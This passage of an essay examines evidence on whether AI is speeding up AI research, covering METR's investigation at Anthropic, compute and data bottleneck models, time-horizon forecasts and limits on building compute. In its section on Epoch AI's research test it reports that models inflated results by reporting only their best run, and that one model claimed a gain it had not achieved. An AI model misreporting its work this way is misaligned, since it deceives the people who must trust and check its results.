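A METR experiment from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that AI can also run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models may get further.

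Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. A program can check within minutes whether a change has made training faster, so AI can try thousands of changes. Checking whether a model has become a better manager or doctor takes longer. AI could therefore become much better at coding and mathematics while improving no faster than before at other kinds of work.

### Can more AI researchers make up for too few chips?

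A company that can run a million AI researchers still needs chips to test their ideas. Two of Cunningham's co-authors had tried to find out how much this matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers, how much more of it did each company use per researcher? Their basic equation is

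ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a company can make up fairly well for a lack of chips with more researchers. When σ is near zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions.

With this equation, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. They then tried a model based on the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. A laboratory that builds larger models may also need larger experiments, which would make each useful experiment more expensive even as chips get cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ was –0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

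Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and AI increases research labour tenfold with no new chips. Research effort then rises about 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and their staff figures included people who didn't do research. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10 percent of research and development compute. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

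AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. If a researcher can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's estimates assume that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests, an assumption that may not stay true.

### Would a shortage of data stop it?

In the Forethought essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a lack of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. An intelligence explosion here means a very rapid rise in AI's abilities after AI takes over AI research.

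Sceptics point out that past progress relied on ever more training data. Davidson replies that better algorithms get the same results from less data as well as less compute. Researchers can also reuse data in every experiment, so they can run more of them without collecting more text.

Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and from software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts at a task, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Davidson expects this to be slower but possible, partly because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it.

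New methods bring a similar difficulty. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few AI-written reports to learn from, and current models learn badly from so few examples. AI could write the missing tutorials and programs itself, but that would take time and computing power.

Davidson's main argument is that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up.

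This works only if the delay doesn't grow. If the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each lasts 18 months and the acceleration disappears. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant delay, such as every new method starting without a library of human writing. But nobody has observed AI research well beyond human level, so there is no evidence on how the delay would change.

Another sceptical reply, which Cunningham and colleagues take seriously, is that much of what people call algorithmic progress may really be better data, as Patel and Han found for small models. If part of that gain came from collecting and filtering human writing, that part must slow once developers have used the best writing. Davidson accepts that this may make forecasts of an explosion too aggressive, but would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the time it takes.

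The essay makes two larger concessions. A shortage of suitable data might significantly delay when AI can take over AI research. And if algorithms improve only half as fast once training compute stops growing, that could prevent an acceleration. Davidson classes this second obstacle as a compute bottleneck, so it doesn't contradict the essay's title.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has already sped up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time investigators working there between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

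Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included other developers' models, it was 1.4. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

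According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2.

Outsiders can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

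In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed what Anthropic had said about this risk in August. It agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A doubling of pace doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff during the period, and on the rough calculation above, a loop with a strength of 0.59 could more than double their effect. To show that the loop's strength had passed 1, METR would have to find that progress kept speeding up while chips and staff stayed fixed. METR did report seeing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in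 2027*.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, which could produce a jump of about the size observed. A company that moved from Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning (6 points a year) to the recent 14 points a year would appear to speed up 2.3-fold even if AI gave its researchers no help.

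Epoch AI warns that reasoning may not be the only cause of the faster trend. Around the same time, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But nostalgebraist's explanation, late reasoning training, doesn't easily account for the whole acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason step by step in February 2025, so Anthropic got some of the benefit during METR's earlier period, which should make the later speed-up look smaller. The explanation works only if most of the benefit came after that earlier period.

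If Anthropic's pace rose because it started reasoning training late, the pace should rise only once and then level off near that of its competitors. If the cause is AI's growing ability to do research, the pace should keep rising as models improve. One year of scores with such a wide margin of error is not yet enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Much of the talk of acceleration began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own index. The technology writer Ramez Naam has been sceptical about the size of this jump. Anthropic may pay more attention to the benchmarks in that index than to others, which would inflate its scores. A single model can also do unusually well by chance, or because its developer made it much larger than usual. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was larger.

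A larger model would bring forward progress that Anthropic might otherwise have made later. If a company normally doubles the size of its models each year and then makes one four times as large as the last, it gets two years' growth at once. It can't repeat that every year without increasing its spending much faster.

METR's later assessment partly answers this objection. METR examined models from several more months and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But its main figure still comes from Anthropic's index, and the lower figure of 1.4 shows how much the result depends on which models METR included.

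### Can AI make a discovery by itself?

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could do a complete research project. Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

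GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. A more generous calculation gives 35 percent, but it leaves out how much the model's technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, although the model claimed that it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting only the best one. Chance affects the result of each run, so if a useless technique scores between 48 and 52, reporting only the best run can make it look two points better than its average. The models did this even though their notes indicated that it would inflate their scores. People therefore have to check such work carefully, which takes up some of the time that AI saves.

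Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human-written paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique. No model matched the paper's result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text, so having the right idea was not enough.

The test sets a high bar because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Many human teams would also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of GPU time, but the comparison leaves out those failures. Testing one technique also can't show how often AI would succeed across the field.

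Models do much better when people tell them what to do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller OpenAI model's training by itself, from fairly vague instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of method, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. An AI that does incremental work well can double a company's pace without making any major discovery.

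### What researchers expect to hold AI back

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them researchers at AI companies or universities. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

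Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups may be biased. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Some academics said talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation.

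The sample was also small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so they are more useful as a list of possible obstacles than as evidence about how AI research works now. Epoch AI's later test gives some support to those who expected AI to have trouble with ideas, but AI still had trouble carrying ideas out as well.

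### More ability or more obstacles?

In an AI research loop, progress comes from having more capable researchers, and every obstacle weakens the loop. A shortage of chips for experiments, for example, reduces how much a better model can add to research. This differs from the bottleneck explanation of progress, in which an obstacle causes progress by making people look for a way around it.

The evidence fits the research loop better. METR found the speed-up at a company with some of the largest computing resources in the world, and saw no bottleneck that would soon stop it. Whitfill and Wu's two models give different estimates of how much a shortage of computing power would hold AI researchers back, but a shortage doesn't make them more productive in either model.

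The two loops could still work together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's best algorithms suit huge training runs partly because companies expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might look for algorithms that get more out of the same chips. That would be induced innovation, and thousands of AI agents might find such algorithms much faster than DeepSeek's engineers did.

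If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 15-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at its present pace. They now improve threefold a year. Doubling that rate would achieve two years' gains in one, which is only about a ninefold improvement.

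## What do the different answers imply for forecasts?

Someone who thinks obstacles lead to their own solutions can forecast AI progress by extending the current trend, because the next obstacle shouldn't slow it any more than the last one did. If money drives progress, the forecaster has to estimate how much computing power companies will be able to buy. If AI is taking over its own development, the rate at which it is getting better at research matters more. These approaches can give dates several years apart for the same level of capability.

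### If computing power sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's time horizons if companies' computing power grew more slowly. They assume that a model's horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C. Algorithms improve through experiments:

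growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but the A^β term slows it as the easy ideas run out.

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If A lags behind, the fraction rises and A speeds up. If A gets ahead, the fraction falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at the growth rate that keeps the fraction constant:

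growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, and companies always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same way, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which under these assumptions means γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of fivefold growth gives growth of √5, or about 2.24-fold.

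Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so their horizons should rise in a straight line with compute on a chart with logarithmic axes. A single slope for both families accounted for 91 percent of the variation within them. Adjusting for how well each model's size suited the amount of text it learned from raised that to 95 percent. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same.

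The line flattened slightly at the top, and allowing for this increased the researchers' forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The test also leaves out half of the argument. It can't show whether fewer experiments would slow the invention of better algorithms, because algorithms hardly vary within a family.

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend would suggest. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

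Whitfill and colleagues leave AI-driven research out of their model. Experiments are the only input to better algorithms in their equation, so a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. They acknowledge that the model stops being accurate if AI research begins to accelerate by itself. Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent.

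### How the forecast has held up

The forecast starts from a trend that now looks too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

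On the new tasks, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, compared with an earlier estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. At a doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached about 6.5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours, models would reach one-month tasks in the spring of 2028 even at the old seven-month pace, and in mid-2027 at the pace since 2023.

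These results count against the forecast's dates more than its reasoning, because the slowdown in compute growth isn't due until about 2028. The speed-up since 2024 is a bigger problem for the reasoning. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth should have roughly doubled too. But training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, and growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023.

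Reinforcement learning could explain the difference, because companies could increase it very quickly from a low starting point. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November update still found some abilities improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

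The recent trend may also look faster than it should, because models could move quickly through the easy stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. But this can't explain the jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because both models were well beyond that stretch. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit the data about equally well, so it is hard to choose one growth rate to project forward.

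### From two working days to a month

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could measure reliably in mid-2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. Suppose also that horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year.

If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the doubling time for horizons rises to eight months when compute growth halves. If spending stays flat, compute grows by about 49 percent a year, only because chips get cheaper. Since ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25, horizons then grow at about a quarter of the original pace.

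| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.24-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending) | 16 months | About 54 months |

AI-driven research could shorten all of these times, but how much depends on how strong the feedback loop is. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, AI only multiplies the effect of new chips and other outside inputs. Slower growth in compute would then still slow progress, and the two slower cases would still take roughly two and four times as long as the fast one.

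If the loop gets stronger as models improve, progress speeds up in all three cases, and the slowest case's forecast shortens by the most months. Suppose the loop becomes strong enough to speed up progress without more chips after 1.7 doublings, halfway to the one-month horizon. The three cases would reach that point after about 7, 14 and 27 months. A company with flat spending would still have to divide the same chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

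*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will take over research much sooner than Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions allow. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The update says a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the group's most bullish member, had given this milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

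The forecasters changed their forecasts after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks only in 2033 can hardly both be right, because such a researcher could surely complete many of those tasks. The 2027 date relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate from one company, and the 2033 date depends on ignoring AI's contribution to research.

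### How fast can companies add computing power?

A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but very large projects need new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how the wait grows with a developer's total investment in compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
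| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. They expect investors to want some return on one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. A tenfold increase every 1.5 years is 4.6-fold growth a year. If each step takes a year longer, growth falls to 2.5-fold a year. They estimated that OpenAI's past growth would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

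Training runs could keep growing quickly for a year or two after that slowdown began, because a company can move chips from other work to training. Figures for training compute would not show the slowdown during that time. But researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, which could make better algorithms harder to find.

More money helps an AI company most when someone else already has what it needs. The company can outbid another customer for chips or electricity almost immediately, but that doesn't increase the world's supply. Money can also shorten construction. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years. Companies can save time by starting work on permits before they have all their funding, or by putting up several buildings at once.

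Power takes longer, since large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Edelman and Ho assume two to three years for AI projects because they expect developers to overcome some of the usual delays. Local opposition can stop even a funded project. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

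Chip production is the hardest part to speed up. ASML takes about 12 to 18 months to deliver chip-making equipment, and then the factory has to install it and learn to produce chips with few defects. A company that doubles its offer today may get a larger share of next year's chips, but it can't double the total supply. Memory supply is also slow to grow because only a few manufacturers make the fast memory that AI chips need, and they too take years to add factories.

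Extra money can't make up for investors' lack of patience, because investors would have to provide that money. In early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Higher sales would help more. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. If investors see returns this quickly, they may not wait to see whether one data centre succeeds before funding the next.

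Edelman and Ho still expected longer waits to slow compute growth, but their estimate of the effect is rough, and they thought each tenfold increase might add only four months to the wait. Robots and AI systems that do design work could also speed up construction, but AI would first have to become much more useful outside software.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

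Todd had also been too cautious. In March 2025 he extrapolated existing trends to estimate AI's abilities by the end of 2026, and models improved faster than he had estimated.

Forecasters who thought the shortage of training text would stop progress can fairly be criticized for treating bottlenecks as fixed and forgetting that people would find ways around them. That criticism doesn't apply to Todd, whose forecast was too slow even though he predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software for AI agents would all keep improving models until 2028.

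In January 2026 Cotra, like Todd, expected progress to continue but underestimated how much it would speed up. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

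These 18 months also can't show whether forecasters worry too much about compute, because compute kept growing throughout. A forecast that construction delays will slow progress in 2029 could still be right.

Forecasts that rely on AI-driven research have sometimes predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 percent. By November, METR's estimate of AI's effect on research at Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. These results may differ because faster research takes time to show in released models, or because METR's estimate is too high.

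### Long tasks in tests, short tasks at work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam's comparison draws on data about AI use inside Google and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For 1 September, converting capability scores to METR's scale gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

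Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the gap fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. These figures also compare real work with horizons converted from benchmark scores, not with horizons that METR measured directly.

METR also measures task length differently, by how long a task takes skilled people who are new to the project, much like freelancers. It warns that employees who already know the work would usually be faster. If a problem takes a freelancer three hours and an employee 20 minutes, an AI that fixes it has completed a three-hour task by METR's measure and a 20-minute task by the company's.

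An 80 percent standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15 percent of employees' requests are impossible or too vague, AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Its horizon will then be much shorter, even if it is just as capable.

These problems don't remove the gap. METR's tests mostly give AI a clear goal and check the answer automatically, while real projects often have neither a clear goal nor an automatic check. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's November update, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the models also did worse than people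 at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap affects forecasts even if progress in real work is as fast as in tests. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI would reach a given horizon in real work about 20 months later than in tests. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would make the delay longer. But four months is a short period, and the task data reflect changes in what employees ask AI to do as well as changes in AI itself.

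Forecasts for longer tasks also depend on how well AI can divide work. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job, but they often split a month-long software project among several workers. If AI managers could divide such projects well enough, AI might go from one-week tasks to much longer ones without many more doublings in ability. A commenter on *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objected that junior programmers who handle tasks of several weeks can't necessarily lead huge projects. Dividing the work can take judgement and a good understanding of the whole project.

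Stanford University's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. Its November 2026 report, as Constantin describes it, finds that good new data for larger training runs is running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase of progress to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The report also says that AI's economic impact isn't visible in national statistics or company returns, and that AI "is not yet paying its way".

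The loss records that OpenAI published less than two weeks later showed that these limits had not stopped progress in pretraining. But better methods and data probably explain much of that progress, which fits the panel's expectation that algorithms would matter more. AI companies' revenue can also grow quickly while their returns stay poor. For example, a developer may sell $10 billion of AI services while spending $15 billion to provide them, and its customers may not yet earn enough from those services to cover what they pay for them.

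### What would tell the explanations apart?

A large fall in AI funding would be the clearest test, although its effects would take a year or more to appear because companies would finish many data centres already under construction. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that horizons would then grow more slowly, roughly in proportion to compute. If AI research had become self-sustaining, progress would continue at the same pace without the extra chips.

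Measuring algorithmic efficiency separately during such a fall in funding would help. Suppose developers had been reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability score by two-thirds a year. After funding falls, that reduction should speed up if shortages produce better methods overall, and slow down if researchers depend mainly on experiments.

Researchers could get earlier evidence by following a laboratory whose chips and staff stay the same for three years and checking whether each new generation of its models improves as much as the last. They would need to exclude improvements the laboratory gained by copying richer laboratories or distilling their models.

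A big AI company could run a better experiment by giving similar research teams the same number of chips but letting only half the teams, chosen at random, use its newest model. The difference in their results would show how much the model helped. OpenAI's existing figures can't separate the effect of its models from the effect of more chips. eWeek reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026 as more staff used the company's coding agent, but the supply of compute had also grown substantially.

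Chip prices are weaker evidence. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported a 30 percent rise over four months in early 2026. Better algorithms could cause such a rise by making every chip more useful, but so could a construction delay or a sudden increase in demand for coding agents. To tell these causes apart, analysts would also need to know how many chips had become available and how companies were using them.

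A coordinated slowdown would test whether people can choose the pace of AI progress. Researchers would have to check whether capability growth fell across all the leading companies while funding stayed available, and whether it remained lower after the restrictions ended. A rapid catch-up afterwards would mean that the slowdown had only delayed progress.
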